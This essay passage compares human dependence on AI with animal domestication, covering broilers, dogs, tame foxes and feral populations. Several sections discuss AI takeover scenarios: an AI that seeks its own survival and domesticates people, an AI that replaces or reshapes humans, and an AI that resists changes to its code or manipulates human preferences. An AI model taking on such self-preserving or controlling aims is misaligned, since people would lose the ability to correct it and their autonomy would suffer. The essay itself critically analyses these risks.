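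The remark vividly describes subordination. People decide where a chicken lives, what it eats and when it dies. A caged junglefowl is just as much under human control as a broiler, but it could live well if someone released it. The broiler is dependent because of what breeders did to its body, so a gap in intelligence between AI and people would not by itself make people unable to live without AI.

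The chicken analogy also fits poorly with another fear Hinton expressed in the RNZ interview, that "we'd no longer be needed". Chickens are so numerous because people need them. Humans who were no longer useful would be more like horses after tractors arrived.

It is also hard to say what AI would farm humans for. Machines have no use for meat, and they could probably build something stronger than human muscle. The most plausible product is information about people, such as their approval. If developers rewarded a system for the number of people who reported being satisfied, it might benefit from having many people who were easy to satisfy, whether or not their lives were good. Russell worries about a mild version of this, in which a machine changes people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Nobody has shown a system that controls people's living conditions in this way, and developers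 could choose a better objective.

### Large numbers and bad lives

In *Sapiens*, published in English in 2014, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that domesticated chickens and cattle are great evolutionary successes, measured by the number of copies of their DNA, even though many individual animals live miserable lives. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he suggests that the way people treat animals is the best available model for how superhuman beings might treat ordinary humans.

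Broilers support the first part of his argument. The US industry slaughtered more than nine billion of them in 2018, and *The 'sustainability gap' of US broiler chicken production* lists skin inflammation, lameness, ascites, crowding and dirty litter as common problems. Similarly, even if AI kept humans numerous, those humans might live badly.

The comparison does not establish that people who depended on AI would have bad lives. Broilers suffer because farmers earn money from meat, and a bird can produce a lot of meat while in pain. When a product depends on the animal's condition, the owner has a reason to look after the animal. Chinese farmers, for example, have a reason to raise slower-growing birds because of their flavour. An AI system that valued human welfare for its own sake would have a stronger reason to look after people. Harari's model is most worrying for AI systems whose goals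 require something from people that miserable people could supply just as well.

The broilers' success in numbers could also end faster than the horses' did. Horses live for many years, so their numbers took decades to collapse, but a broiler lives only five to seven weeks. If people stopped eating chicken and farmers ordered no more chicks, the sheds would be empty within two months.

### What could happen to people without breeding

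Broilers changed very quickly by evolutionary standards. The Alberta comparison covers 48 years, or roughly 50 generations if chickens breed once a year. Fifty human generations would take about 1,250 years. Chickens also suit selective breeding because a hen can have 120 offspring a year and a cock close to 1,000, so breeders can breed from only the best few. Martin Zuidhof, one of the Alberta researchers, said cattle have changed less because a cow may have only one calf a year. Humans have offspring even less often.

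Nobody has shown that AI has this kind of control over human reproduction. A poultry breeder decides which birds have offspring, while a dating app may influence which people meet. Gene editing could produce dependence faster than selective breeding, and the silkworm experiments suggest that changing one gene can be enough to destroy a complex ability. But a caretaker would already need extraordinary power over people to edit their genes this way, and that power would be a greater concern than their dependence.

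The other routes to dependence require less control.

| Route to dependence | Must someone control reproduction? | How long does it take? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for a product | Yes | Many generations, or fewer with gene editing |
| Decay of unused abilities | No | Many generations if inherited, as little as one if learned |
| Harmful mutations | No, but few individuals must breed | Many generations |
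| Excess numbers | No | As long as the population takes to grow, or other food sources to disappear |
| Uniformity | No | As long as one supplier takes to replace the others |

The most important difference between people and silkworms is that people depend on learned abilities. A silkworm inherits its ability to climb, so the ability can survive many generations without use. People have to learn how to farm, diagnose an illness or repair a power station. If one generation stopped teaching these skills because AI systems had taken over the work, the next could lack them without any genetic change.

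There may already be more people than could be fed without synthetic fertilizer, which much of the world's food supply relies on. AI could widen the gap between the number of people alive and the number who could survive without it, even if the population did not grow. This would happen if farms, water systems and transport came to run only with AI and their owners scrapped the older equipment.

Uniformity could develop even faster with AI. Copies of an AI model can be identical, which even broilers are not, and a company can install a new version everywhere in a day. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. If most hospitals relied on the same AI model, a single fault could likewise affect them all at once.

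As a precaution, people could preserve skills, equipment and rival systems that work without the dominant AI. Muir and his colleagues proposed a similar backup for the chicken industry, in case it needed traits it had lost, by crossing some experimental commercial chickens with native or standard breeds. The hybrid silkworms could climb again because wild silkworms still exist. But such a reserve helps only if people can use it in time. Muir and his colleagues warn that breeding lost traits back into commercial chickens would be slow, and a shed of 50,000 broilers needs feed every day.

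## Dogs and the idea of humans as pets

Farmers feed broilers because they can sell the meat, but most owners of pet dogs pay for food and vet care and get only company in return. Of the animals used as analogies for human dependence on AI, the pet dog has the position people would most willingly accept for themselves, and some well-known technologists have said they would settle for it.

### Where the idea comes from

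Butler used both the dog and the horse in his 1863 analogy, but people usually credit the modern version to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes him as saying that computers might never give control back once they had it, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow takes the quotation from Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In a longer extract on the quotation site Quotewise, the quotation follows a forecast that a machine would match the average human within three to eight years and reach genius level a few months later.

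The attribution is reasonably good because a journalist published the remark under Minsky's name while Minsky was alive to object. Minsky objected to the forecast and said that Darrach had misquoted him, so the exact wording of the rest is also uncertain. He may also have been joking. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to print anything outrageous unless Minsky said it three times.

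Two entrepreneurs revived the idea in 2015. Elon Musk told the podcast StarTalk that people would be like a pet Labrador to a superintelligent machine, if they were lucky. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wondered in a newspaper interview whether humans would become gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. A few months later he was more optimistic. He told a conference in Texas that intelligent machines would want to look after people, and that he had begun feeding his own dog fillet steak because he wanted to treat it as he would like to be treated. Wozniak seemed to look forward to life as a pet, whereas Minsky and Musk thought only that it would be better than the alternatives.

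### Domestication instead of extinction

Brent Skorup, who works on technology policy, argues for the prediction at more length in the Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*. He thinks AI is far more likely to domesticate people than to kill them. He says an AI system clever enough to seek its own survival would realise that without people, nobody would pay for its servers, replace their fans or stop squirrels from chewing its cables. If it tried to exterminate people, millions would smash computers or retreat to the mountains and fight on. He argues that the system would do better to reward people who helped it, and perhaps to create other systems that tried different ways of winning human support.

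This is Butler's argument from need, and it has the same time limit, because it protects people only until robots can repair the cables. Skorup also says that in other contexts gaps in intelligence have led to submission rather than annihilation, and he gives the taming of wolves as a comparison. Submission worked well for the ancestors of dogs, and there are now at least 700 million dogs. But the wolves that stayed wild lost much of their range, as people trapped, poisoned and shot them until few were left in western Europe or in the United States outside Alaska. Perhaps 250,000 wolves remain worldwide.

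Skorup has a better argument that does not depend on an AI system's goals. American cities still have motorways that damaged the neighbourhoods they cut through, because too many people now rely on them. He expects AI to become equally hard to remove. He also expects banks and airlines to use AI to exclude dissidents, disruptive drunks and aggressive protesters, while compliant people ride in robotaxis. This would reward docility, as people's treatment of wolves once did, though it would act on behaviour rather than on who has offspring.

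### How wolves became dogs

Wolves began to turn into dogs at least 15,000 years ago, before anyone farmed. According to the commensal account, the wolves that feared people least fed best around human camps and left more pups. Another account is that hunters raised wolf pups and kept the ones that didn't bite. The accounts differ over how far people intended this, but in both the tamer animals were the ones that bred. In his lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, the computer scientist Jones (2026) favours the commensal account. He says domestication came through comfort rather than force, and asks where the campfires of AI are and who is choosing to sit beside them.

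The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev tried to repeat domestication with silver foxes. In 1959 he and his colleague Lyudmila Trut started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. When each pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. Staff repeated the test every month until the fox was about seven months old, then graded it. Foxes in the lowest grade fled or bit, those in the middle tolerated handling, and those in the top grade wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation Trut needed a new "elite" grade for foxes that sought people out and licked them. The experimenters usually bred no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. The foxes lived in cages and nobody trained them, so changes between generations would mostly reflect inheritance.

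Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth and at least 70 per cent by the late 1990s. Trut also reported physical changes. About 12 per cent of the tame foxes had a white star on the forehead, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary farm foxes, and 9 per cent had curled tails, compared with 0.8 per cent. Floppy ears, the best-known change, were rare in both groups. Many biologists concluded that selecting for tameness alone can produce the "domestication syndrome", a set of physical traits that many domestic animals are supposed to share.

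Lord, Larson and two colleagues disputed this in 2019. They traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred them since the late nineteenth century, and found photographs from the 1920s of friendly foxes with white patches. Some traits attributed to the experiment were therefore older than it, and could have become common by chance in a small breeding population. Trut and others replied that Belyaev's first foxes mostly feared or attacked people and that the Canadian animals were a poor comparison. The two sides disagree about coats and tails, but neither doubts that selection made the foxes much tamer, which is the result relevant to AI.

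The forum post *Are we the Wolves now?* describes how AI might do the same to people, first by encouraging couples with preferred traits and later by editing genes. Breeding would be far slower in people than in foxes, but rewards for docile behaviour, like those Skorup describes, could change people within a lifetime.

### What tameness cost dogs

In 2003 Ádám Miklósi and colleagues in Budapest taught dogs and hand-raised wolves to get food by pulling a rope or opening a bin, and then made the task impossible. The dogs soon looked back at the person behind them, while the wolves mostly kept trying. The researchers saw this as a sign that dogs are good at communicating with people.

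Monique Udell suspected that dogs give up sooner than wolves, so in 2015 she tested both with a puzzle box they could open. Eight of her ten wolves got the food out, but only one of her twenty dogs did, and a familiar person's presence made no difference. When the person encouraged them, the dogs spent more time on the box but succeeded only a little more often. In 2017 Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found that wolves persisted longer than every group of dogs they tested, including free-ranging dogs with little experience of human help. In both species, animals that gave up sooner also looked at people sooner.

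Giving up early is sensible for a dog whose owner can open the box, and is a disadvantage only when nobody is there to help. The experiments suggest that a species can lose the habit of trying to solve problems while it is still able to solve them. They do not show that dogs are less intelligent than wolves.

Breeding for looks has done more obvious damage to pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs, whose faces are so short that many of them struggle to breathe. In a survey of British pedigree dogs published in 2010, vets had delivered more than 80 per cent of bulldog and French bulldog litters by caesarean section, largely because the puppies' heads are too big for the mother's pelvis. Without vets, both breeds would have great difficulty reproducing, so they are dependent in much the same way as broilers, though broilers were bred for meat.

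Their owners are very fond of them. In a Royal Veterinary College survey of more than 2,000 owners of these three breeds, 93 per cent said they would choose the same breed again. Flat faces and large eyes may appeal to owners partly because they resemble a baby's. Affection gives an owner a reason to pay for the operation, but it doesn't reliably stop the owner from wanting the feature that made it necessary. An AI system that liked human company could similarly favour traits that were bad for the people who had them.

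### Would a caretaker keep the original?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that an AI's taste for companions would protect humans. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A student's summary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)* (Dineen, 2026), reports their view that AI would not keep people as pets, because humans are flawed and a superintelligence could probably design a better pet.

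People who wanted an animal companion started with wolves and, over thousands of years, ended up with dogs such as spaniels. Hardly anyone with a spaniel would prefer a wolf, and people who like dogs have done very little for wolves. Those who want wolves to survive mostly value them as wild animals rather than as companions, and this protects wolves in different places from those where people keep pets.

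In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that even a wish to preserve humans might end in their replacement, because a mind's preferences affect one another. People who love nature would still remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony if they could. An AI system that wanted to preserve humans would probably have other preferences, and would edit humans to suit them. Soares had made a similar point about horses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He agrees that horses survive because people like having them around, but says that to keep humans alive, an AI system would have to like them more than anything it could build by taking their bodies apart. In a parable he wrote in 2023, which appears in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, an AI system fills galaxies with vaguely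 human-shaped puppets that satisfy drives it picked up in training, with nobody left to watch them.

Replacement is less likely than the argument suggests, though, because affection is often for a particular individual. Owners don't usually exchange a dog that has grown old and smelly for a better one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a more general form of this attitude, arguing that it is reasonable to keep a particular valuable thing even when something more valuable could take its place. If an AI system became attached to people in this way, the people alive at the time might be safe.

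If AI systems kept humans as pets, future generations would have less protection than people already alive. A dog's owner may have it neutered, care for it until it dies and then buy a different breed. An AI system could likewise treat every living person with great kindness and not care whether more humans were born.

### How little concern would be enough?

A common reply to pessimists is that keeping humans would take so few of an AI's resources that even very slight concern for them would be enough. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A system that controlled all of the Sun's output and used a billionth of it for people could give them roughly twice the sunlight that now reaches the Earth. A system that had spread to other stars could do the same with a far smaller share of its energy.

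Sparing people would hold the system back more at the beginning. Before it left the Earth, it would have no other resources, and every field or river that it left to people would slow it down. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival. If it valued their survival at a billionth of everything it aimed to achieve, it would spare them only when the delay and the risk together reduced what it could expect to achieve by less than a billionth. A one-in-a-million chance that people would ruin its plans would reduce it by a thousand times that much. Slight concern for people might therefore be enough for a system that was already secure, but not for one that people could still threaten.

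Even if looking after humans would take few resources, the system would also need some concern for them. It might pick this up from human writing, since many people would not want to wipe out a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, even if it got in their way. But the same writing contains plenty of cruelty, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems would adopt preferences merely from reading about them. The two suspect that only humans tend to do this.

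An AI system that enjoys having human-like creatures around could get them by altering people or building substitutes, but one that wants existing people to get what they want could do neither without their agreement. This second kind of concern answers the replacement objection directly, and it doesn't require any fondness for humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that an AI that cared a little about humans could still easily care in the wrong way. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity died the first time someone wished for it. It might hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s, or let those values change while steering them towards its own strange tastes. It might count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these examples to illustrate how many things "caring a little" could mean, not as predictions, and they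 expect reality to be weirder.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) questions how likely such errors are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution, which favoured people who reproduced but left them craving ice cream. Kraus answers, like critics of the gorilla comparison, that evolution had no engineers to check its results. He also thinks that people might survive even if AI systems did not share human values perfectly, and says that nobody yet knows how hard the problem is. On the evidence of dogs, the replacement objection is a good reason not to rely on affection, but a weaker reason to think that developers could never build a system that respected what people wanted.

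### An AI that cares like a mother

Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2025 that developers give AI systems something like a maternal instinct. In an interview published as Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), he says that a baby and its mother are the only case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He explains that this works because mothers evolved to care so strongly. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, and hormones reward her for looking after it. He expects the heads of technology companies to dislike the idea because humans would be the babies.

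Hinton argues that a superintelligent system that cared about people would not remove its maternal instinct, even if it could rewrite its own code. Most mothers would not switch off their maternal feelings if they could, even to make life easier, because they know the child would suffer, and he expects the system to refuse for the same reason. He thinks only other "AI mothers" could restrain a rogue system that didn't care about people.

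The comparison has one clear advantage over the pet analogy, which is that a mother is attached to the child she has and wants the best for it whatever its abilities, so she doesn't want to trade it for a more satisfying one. But real mothers are less reliable than Hinton implies. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented many societies in which mothers abandoned newborns when they were too poor or had too little help to raise them. Parental instincts also respond to signals that something else can imitate. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick begs like a whole nest of young warblers. A maternal AI system might likewise care for whatever produced the strongest signs of human need.

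If a caring system would protect its instinct from changes to its code, so would a system whose instinct was slightly wrong. Developers might then get only one attempt, as Bostrom fears, and Hinton's proposal includes no method for getting the instinct right.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to this aim, telling CNN in August 2025 that it was the wrong way to frame the problem and that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity or agency. Hinton could reply that people may not get to choose, because machines will be more intelligent whatever anyone prefers. But his comparison to a mother is compatible with her concern. A good mother spends years teaching her child to manage without her. If AI systems cared for people as good mothers do, they would try to make people more capable rather than keep them permanently dependent.

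### Is a well-kept life a loss?

Sparrow argues that people should not want to be pets, even of a perfectly kind AI. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else dominates them. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never interferes. A dog allowed to roam the whole house still depends on its owner's permission. Pettit's test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that humans would instead work to please AI, as dogs work to please the people who feed them.

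Governments can interfere in people's lives too, but citizens can challenge a government's decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. Sparrow thinks people could not do this with a superintelligence. Even one that merely carried out people's decisions would obey only because it wanted to. On this view, making AI friendly does not solve the problem, and people should reconsider whether to build it at all.

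Sparrow is right that kindness is different from freedom and can't replace it, but how much the difference matters is harder to judge. On Pettit's definition, a system with the power to harm people would dominate them even if it were certain never to want to harm them. Yet few people would think that as bad as a cruel master or extinction. Sparrow admits that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, but he thinks they should at least recognise what they would be giving up.

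The American legal scholar Gary Francione and his partner Anna Charlton live with several rescued dogs and love them, but in a 2016 essay they argue that people should stop breeding pets altogether. They say they would not let dogs breed even if only two were left in the world. A pet depends on its owner for when it eats, where it sleeps and whether it goes outside, and people have bred it to be submissive. They think good treatment cannot make this right, because it is wrong to create a permanently vulnerable being in the first place.

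Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject this reasoning in *Zoopolis* (2011). They agree that people wronged animals by domesticating them, but deny that dependence is undignified in itself. Everyone depends on others in infancy and illness, and many people do in old age. They argue that people lose dignity when others ignore their wishes or treat their needs as a nuisance. Donaldson and Kymlicka draw on work about people with severe intellectual disabilities, who can often express preferences and take part in decisions with the help of someone who knows them well, which they call dependent agency. A dog can have it too, if people learn to notice what the dog wants and let that influence what they do. They conclude that domestic animals should be members of the political community, with rights to medical care, protection and representation.

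How good a dependent life is therefore depends partly on design. Jones describes a Swansea University project with older people living at home. Many systems for the elderly watch for falls and unusual behaviour and alert someone else. The Swansea researchers gave the data back to the residents, as heat maps, objects and stories, so they could make sense of their own lives. Both kinds of system help, but only the second lets residents decide more for themselves. Jones compares people whose AI supplies everything to dogs, and people who can refuse its help to a cat that leaves through a flap in the back door.

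### Adults who once governed themselves

The defence of dependence in *Zoopolis* applies less easily to adult humans. No dog ever lived as a wolf and then lost that life, because the change took thousands of generations. People who came under the care of AI would remember running their own countries and earning their own living. They could reasonably count the change as a loss even if they were healthier and richer afterwards. Their grandchildren might not mind, having known nothing else, but that would be weak evidence that nothing was lost.

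A dog's agency is also limited by the world around it. Klee, in *The place of humans in machine society*, observes that his dog Jasper lives among doorknobs made for human hands and food that people order online. Even if Jasper became cleverer or stronger, he would have no part in running that world. Humans could be in the same position if machines ran everything through systems that even very able people could not operate.

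Under Donaldson and Kymlicka's standard, a caretaker owes more to a more capable dependent. Respecting a dog's agency might mean letting it choose the route of a walk. Adult humans can make laws, run hospitals and change their minds about how they want to live, so a caretaker that respected their agency would have to leave most of those decisions to them, and they would then hardly be pets. Anyone who uses *Zoopolis* to defend a comfortable life under AI therefore has to accept that people should keep a large share of self-government.

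Someone would also have to enforce protections for humans who depend on AI. If a man beats his dog, a neighbour can report him and a court can take the dog away. The dog is protected partly because other humans are as powerful as its owner. Humans under AI would need a comparable check, either from other AI systems, as Hinton suggests for his AI mothers, or from power that people had kept. Francione's remedy makes no sense for humans, since it would mean extinction, but his objection to creating permanent vulnerability still applies. Unlike the wolves that became dogs, people can foresee their dependence and decide how much of it to accept.

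## Feral animals that live without human care

Pigs, goats, cats, pigeons and a number of other domesticated species have populations that feed themselves and breed without human care, though some domesticated animals, such as broilers and bulldogs, depend on people. Biologists call the return to living without human care feralization. By analogy, people who came to depend on AI and then lost it might also recover.

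### Sheep without shepherds

St Kilda is a group of small islands west of Scotland's Outer Hebrides. The last permanent inhabitants left the main island, Hirta, in 1930, and a few years later people moved 107 sheep there from the neighbouring island of Soay. Nobody has managed the flock since. According to *T-helper cell phenotypes are repeatable, positively correlated, and associated with helminth infection*, the flock now varies between about 1,300 and 2,100 animals.

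These swings occur because nearly every mature ewe conceives each year, however crowded the island is, according to the St Kilda Soay Sheep Project's *History*. In one season the flock can grow well beyond what the winter grazing will support. It may then crash, especially if the weather is bad or the flock contains many lambs and males, which are more vulnerable. *Using evolutionary demography to link life history theory* reports that up to 70 per cent of the sheep can die in a crash. Hirta has no predators, so most of these deaths are from hunger, which gut parasites make worse.

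Many sheep also die in ordinary years. *St. Kilda Soay Sheep Project* (Pilkington, Bal and colleagues, 2024) reports counts of 1,700 sheep in the summer of 2022 and 1,854 in August 2023. The second count included 648 lambs born that spring, so only 1,206 of the previous summer's sheep were still alive. If the counts were complete, 29 per cent had died in a year when the researchers described winter mortality as moderate. The lambs more than replaced them, and the flock has also grown over the long term, which the project attributes to warmer weather and better summer plant growth.

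Two vets, David Buckland and Graham Charlesworth, want the Scottish government to give these sheep the same legal protection from starvation as farm sheep. In STV News' *Rare sheep 'starving to death' on St Kilda*, they describe a lamb trying to suckle from its dying mother, and Charlesworth says that many females become pregnant at seven months old and most of them die before giving birth. About 600 sheep starve on Hirta each winter. The National Trust for Scotland, which owns the islands, replied that the gradual rise in numbers "demonstrates a healthy flock". The vets were describing individual sheep, while the trust was describing the whole population, which can do well even when a large share of its members starve. The trust began reviewing its policy in early 2026, and in November Cedar News' *Charity says action needed to help 'starving' sheep on remote island* (2026) reported new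 calls to control the flock's size.

Soay sheep were unusually well prepared for life without people. The trust says in The Herald that islanders had treated the sheep on Soay as wild for hundreds of years, only hunting them occasionally. Soay sheep also shed their wool, which the islanders used to collect from the ground. But a merino's fleece keeps growing until someone shears it. In 2015, rescuers near Canberra caught a stray merino that could hardly walk. A shearer removed about 41 kilograms of wool from it, roughly eight times a normal yearly fleece.

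Even wool breeds can sometimes survive without people. When farmers abandoned New Zealand's Campbell Island in 1931, they left about 4,000 sheep, mostly merino crosses. By 1961 only about 1,000 remained, but the population then began to grow again. Sheep breeds therefore vary greatly in how much they depend on people, and breeding for wool makes survival harder but not always impossible.

### Pigs and chickens

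Spanish expeditions brought domestic pigs to North America in the sixteenth century, and some escaped. Landowners later released Eurasian wild boar for hunting, and the boar interbred with the feral pigs. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that more than 6 million feral pigs now live in at least 35 states, despite years of trapping and shooting. Pigs eat almost anything and start breeding young.

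Some traits bred into domestic animals may even help in the wild. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia et al., 2019), a review of research on feralization, cites evidence that genes from domestic pigs may make wild boar living near farms more fertile. Farmers wanted large litters, which are also useful in a forest with plenty of food. Breeding for a trait that farmers want creates dependence only when the trait makes survival harder, as the broiler chicken's breast muscle does.

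Polynesian settlers brought red junglefowl to Kauai, in Hawaii, by about 1200, and farmers later kept modern chicken breeds there. Hurricanes Iwa (1982) and Iniki (1992) destroyed many of the island's coops, and the chickens escaped into the forest. Volunteer bird counts suggest that the feral population has roughly tripled since Iniki.

To trace the feral birds' origins, *Mixed Ancestry and Admixture in Kauai's Feral Chickens* (Gering, Johnsson and colleagues, 2015) examined DNA from 23 of them, including the part that chickens inherit only from their mothers. In 20 birds, this part belonged to a lineage common in European farm breeds. In the other three, it closely matched DNA from bones left on Kauai before Europeans arrived. Most of the island's birds nevertheless had the red and green plumage of junglefowl. A few had white feathers or yellow legs, which are domestic traits, and the roosters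 among them also tended to crow like farm chickens. The team suspected that natural selection or the birds' choice of mates favours the junglefowl appearance, but the sample was too small to settle this. *Population structure and hybridisation in a population of Hawaiian feral chickens* later dated the interbreeding to about 1981, with a range of 1976 to 1995, which is consistent with the timing of the storms.

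Conditions on Kauai favored escaped chickens. The island is warm and had no established mongooses. People had introduced mongooses to other Hawaiian islands, which may explain why feral chickens are much scarcer there. Tourists may also have fed Kauai's chickens. One likely ancestor of these feral birds is the White Leghorn, which farmers keep for eggs. Kauai's chickens are therefore strong evidence that chickens can live without farmers, but weak evidence that broilers could.

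### What returns and what does not

Animals that go feral do not simply turn back into their wild ancestors, though their behaviour often changes quickly. In the studies that Gering and colleagues review, feral roosters, quail and guppies were warier, more aggressive and more alert to predators than domestic ones. Some of these differences may be learned and some may have evolved, but nobody has systematically separated the two.

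Brains seem to change more slowly. Many domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and most studies have found no increase in brain size after animals went feral. The exception is the dingo, whose ancestors were domestic dogs that reached Australia at least 3,000 years ago. Dingoes have larger brains than domestic dogs of similar size, so other feral animals may not have had enough time to evolve larger brains. Pigs released on the Galápagos Islands about a century ago already differ from farm pigs in the relative size of some brain regions.

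Some domestic traits persist because they are useful. Soay sheep carry a gene variant that gives rams smaller horns. A ram with small horns fathers fewer lambs each year but tends to live longer, and rams with one copy of the variant do best overall.

A lost ability can also return by a new route. Farmers bred rice that keeps its seeds until harvest, but a wild plant needs to scatter them. Two groups of weedy rice in the United States have regained the ability to scatter seeds, each through changes in different genes, without reversing the main change that farmers had selected. Weedy rice in South-East Asia regained it partly by crossing with wild rice, which had never lost it. People who lost a technology might likewise find another way to meet the same need. For example, a town that could not repair its power grid might still build water mills.

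Crossing with a wild relative may be the quickest way for a domestic population to regain a trait it needs, but it is not always an advantage. Hybrids of farmed and wild fish often survive less well than wild fish, because the two sets of genes work badly together or because the farmed genes are better suited to a tank than a river.

### Dogs without owners

Dogs seem to be the most successful feral animals, though many free-roaming dogs have owners who let them wander. *The Effectiveness of Dog Population Management* estimates that about 75 per cent of the world's dogs roam freely, which is more than 500 million dogs.

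Very few of these dogs live without people. They eat leftovers and rubbish, and in villages without toilets they also eat human faeces. *Anthropogenic Food Subsidy to a Commensal Carnivore* describes food from people as crucial to the survival of such populations. People may give them much of this food deliberately. *'Stray appetites'*, a study of dogs in Bangalore, cites researchers who think that more than 80 per cent of free-ranging dogs in the cities of developing countries rely on particular households for food. These dogs can do without leads, kennels and vets, but most would go hungry if people left. Dingoes hunt, so they are better evidence that dogs can feed themselves.

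In *A Dog's World* (2021), the bioethicist Jessica Pierce and the biologist Marc Bekoff consider what would happen to dogs if every human vanished. They draw on research about free-ranging dogs, wolves and coyotes, but nobody can test their conclusions. They expect many dogs would die soon after people disappeared, particularly pets that had never had to find food. Flat-faced breeds would do badly, and medium-sized dogs would probably do better than giant or tiny ones. But Pierce and Bekoff expect dogs as a species to survive. Later generations would live by hunting and scavenging, and would sometimes breed with wolves or coyotes. The book also discusses how owners might prepare their dogs for such a world, mainly by giving them more chances to act for themselves.

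### When a population can recover

A population can outlive its caretaker if even a small share of its members can still find food, avoid danger and raise young. Suppose farmers abandon 10,000 chickens and 98 per cent die. If the 200 survivors double their number every year, the population will pass its original size within six years.

A population with more genetic variety is more likely to include some animals that can cope without human care. Commercial chickens have lost much of this variety. The survivors also need a habitat that can support them. Sheep on Hirta have grass and no predators, but they cannot leave the island if the grass runs out.

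Survival also depends on how quickly human help ends. If farmers withdrew it over many generations, the animals that coped best would leave the most offspring while the others still had some support. Only animals that could already manage alone would live if the help stopped overnight. The Kauai chickens escaped suddenly, but they needed less time to adapt because the forest had food, few predators and junglefowl to breed with.

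These cases make survival in the wild look more likely than it is, because people notice feral populations that succeed and rarely record those that die out. Rabbits in Australia are unusual because historians can count the attempts. Ships brought the first five in 1788, and people imported rabbits at least 90 more times over the next 70 years, yet none of these animals overran the mainland. Then, in 1859, a landowner near Melbourne received 24 rabbits from England, some of them caught in the wild. Joel Alves and colleagues reported in 2022 that most of Australia's rabbits descend from that one shipment, and suggested that it succeeded because of its wild ancestry. Someone who looked only at today's rabbits would conclude that domestic rabbits go feral easily.

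### Extinction, mass death and relearning

Writers on AI risk often treat extinction as the outcome to avoid, and feral animals are some reassurance about extinction. If people lost AI systems that they had come to depend on, some would probably be able to live without them. But most people could still die. If 99 per cent did, about 80 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive three thousand years ago. Humanity would survive, but this would be the worst disaster in its history. Anyone who argues that people "would survive" the loss of AI should therefore specify whether they mean the species or most of the people alive at the time.

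Humans can teach each other skills that most of them have lost, though they have no wild relatives from whom they could recover a lost ability. In 2011, the anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich described how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people among the Inuit of north-western Greenland. The survivors had the same brains and lived on the same coast as before, but they no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. As a result, they could not hunt caribou well, and their numbers fell for decades. In the early 1860s, Inuit from around Baffin Island reached them and taught them the missing skills, which they quickly took up again.

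The Greenlanders had once had the knowledge themselves, but they recovered it only because people from Baffin Island still had it. If the whole world relied on the same AI systems, there might be no outside group left to teach lost skills. Books and videos would help, but many skills are hard to learn without a teacher or practice.

Even if some people kept the skills, they would need time to teach others. Suppose one person in a thousand could grow food without AI, and each could teach ten others per growing season, who could then teach too. The number of skilled people would multiply by 11 each season, so nearly everyone could learn within three seasons. But the world's grain stocks would last only about four months at the present rate of use. To prevent mass death as well as extinction, far more than one person in a thousand would have to keep practicing these skills, or people would have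 to start teaching them before the AI systems failed.

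## How far people depend on AI systems

If every AI system stopped today, probably few people would die. The United Nations estimates that the world's population reached eight billion on 15 November 2022, fifteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Farmers, doctors and engineers were keeping nearly as many people alive then as they are now, before chatbots were in common use, and most of them still know how. But some services would get worse at once, and the number of things people can do only with AI may grow.

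### What would stop

Besides chatbots, AI includes the older machine-learning systems that banks use to screen card payments for fraud, email providers use to filter spam, and grid operators use to forecast electricity demand. Losing these would probably do more harm in the first week than losing chatbots. Banks would have to block more payments or accept more fraud, and grid operators would need more spare capacity in case their forecasts were wrong. Some patients might die in hospitals where software alerts doctors to strokes on brain scans. But many people still working today once grew food, treated water and ran power stations without these systems.

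People mostly use chatbots for things they could do in other ways. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, reported that about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. More than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. In nearly 80 per cent of conversations, people wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing.

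Firms are adopting AI quickly, but they do not all rely on it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent, and a firm whose profits have not changed could probably still go back to its old methods. AI companies may find it hardest to go back, since Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges.

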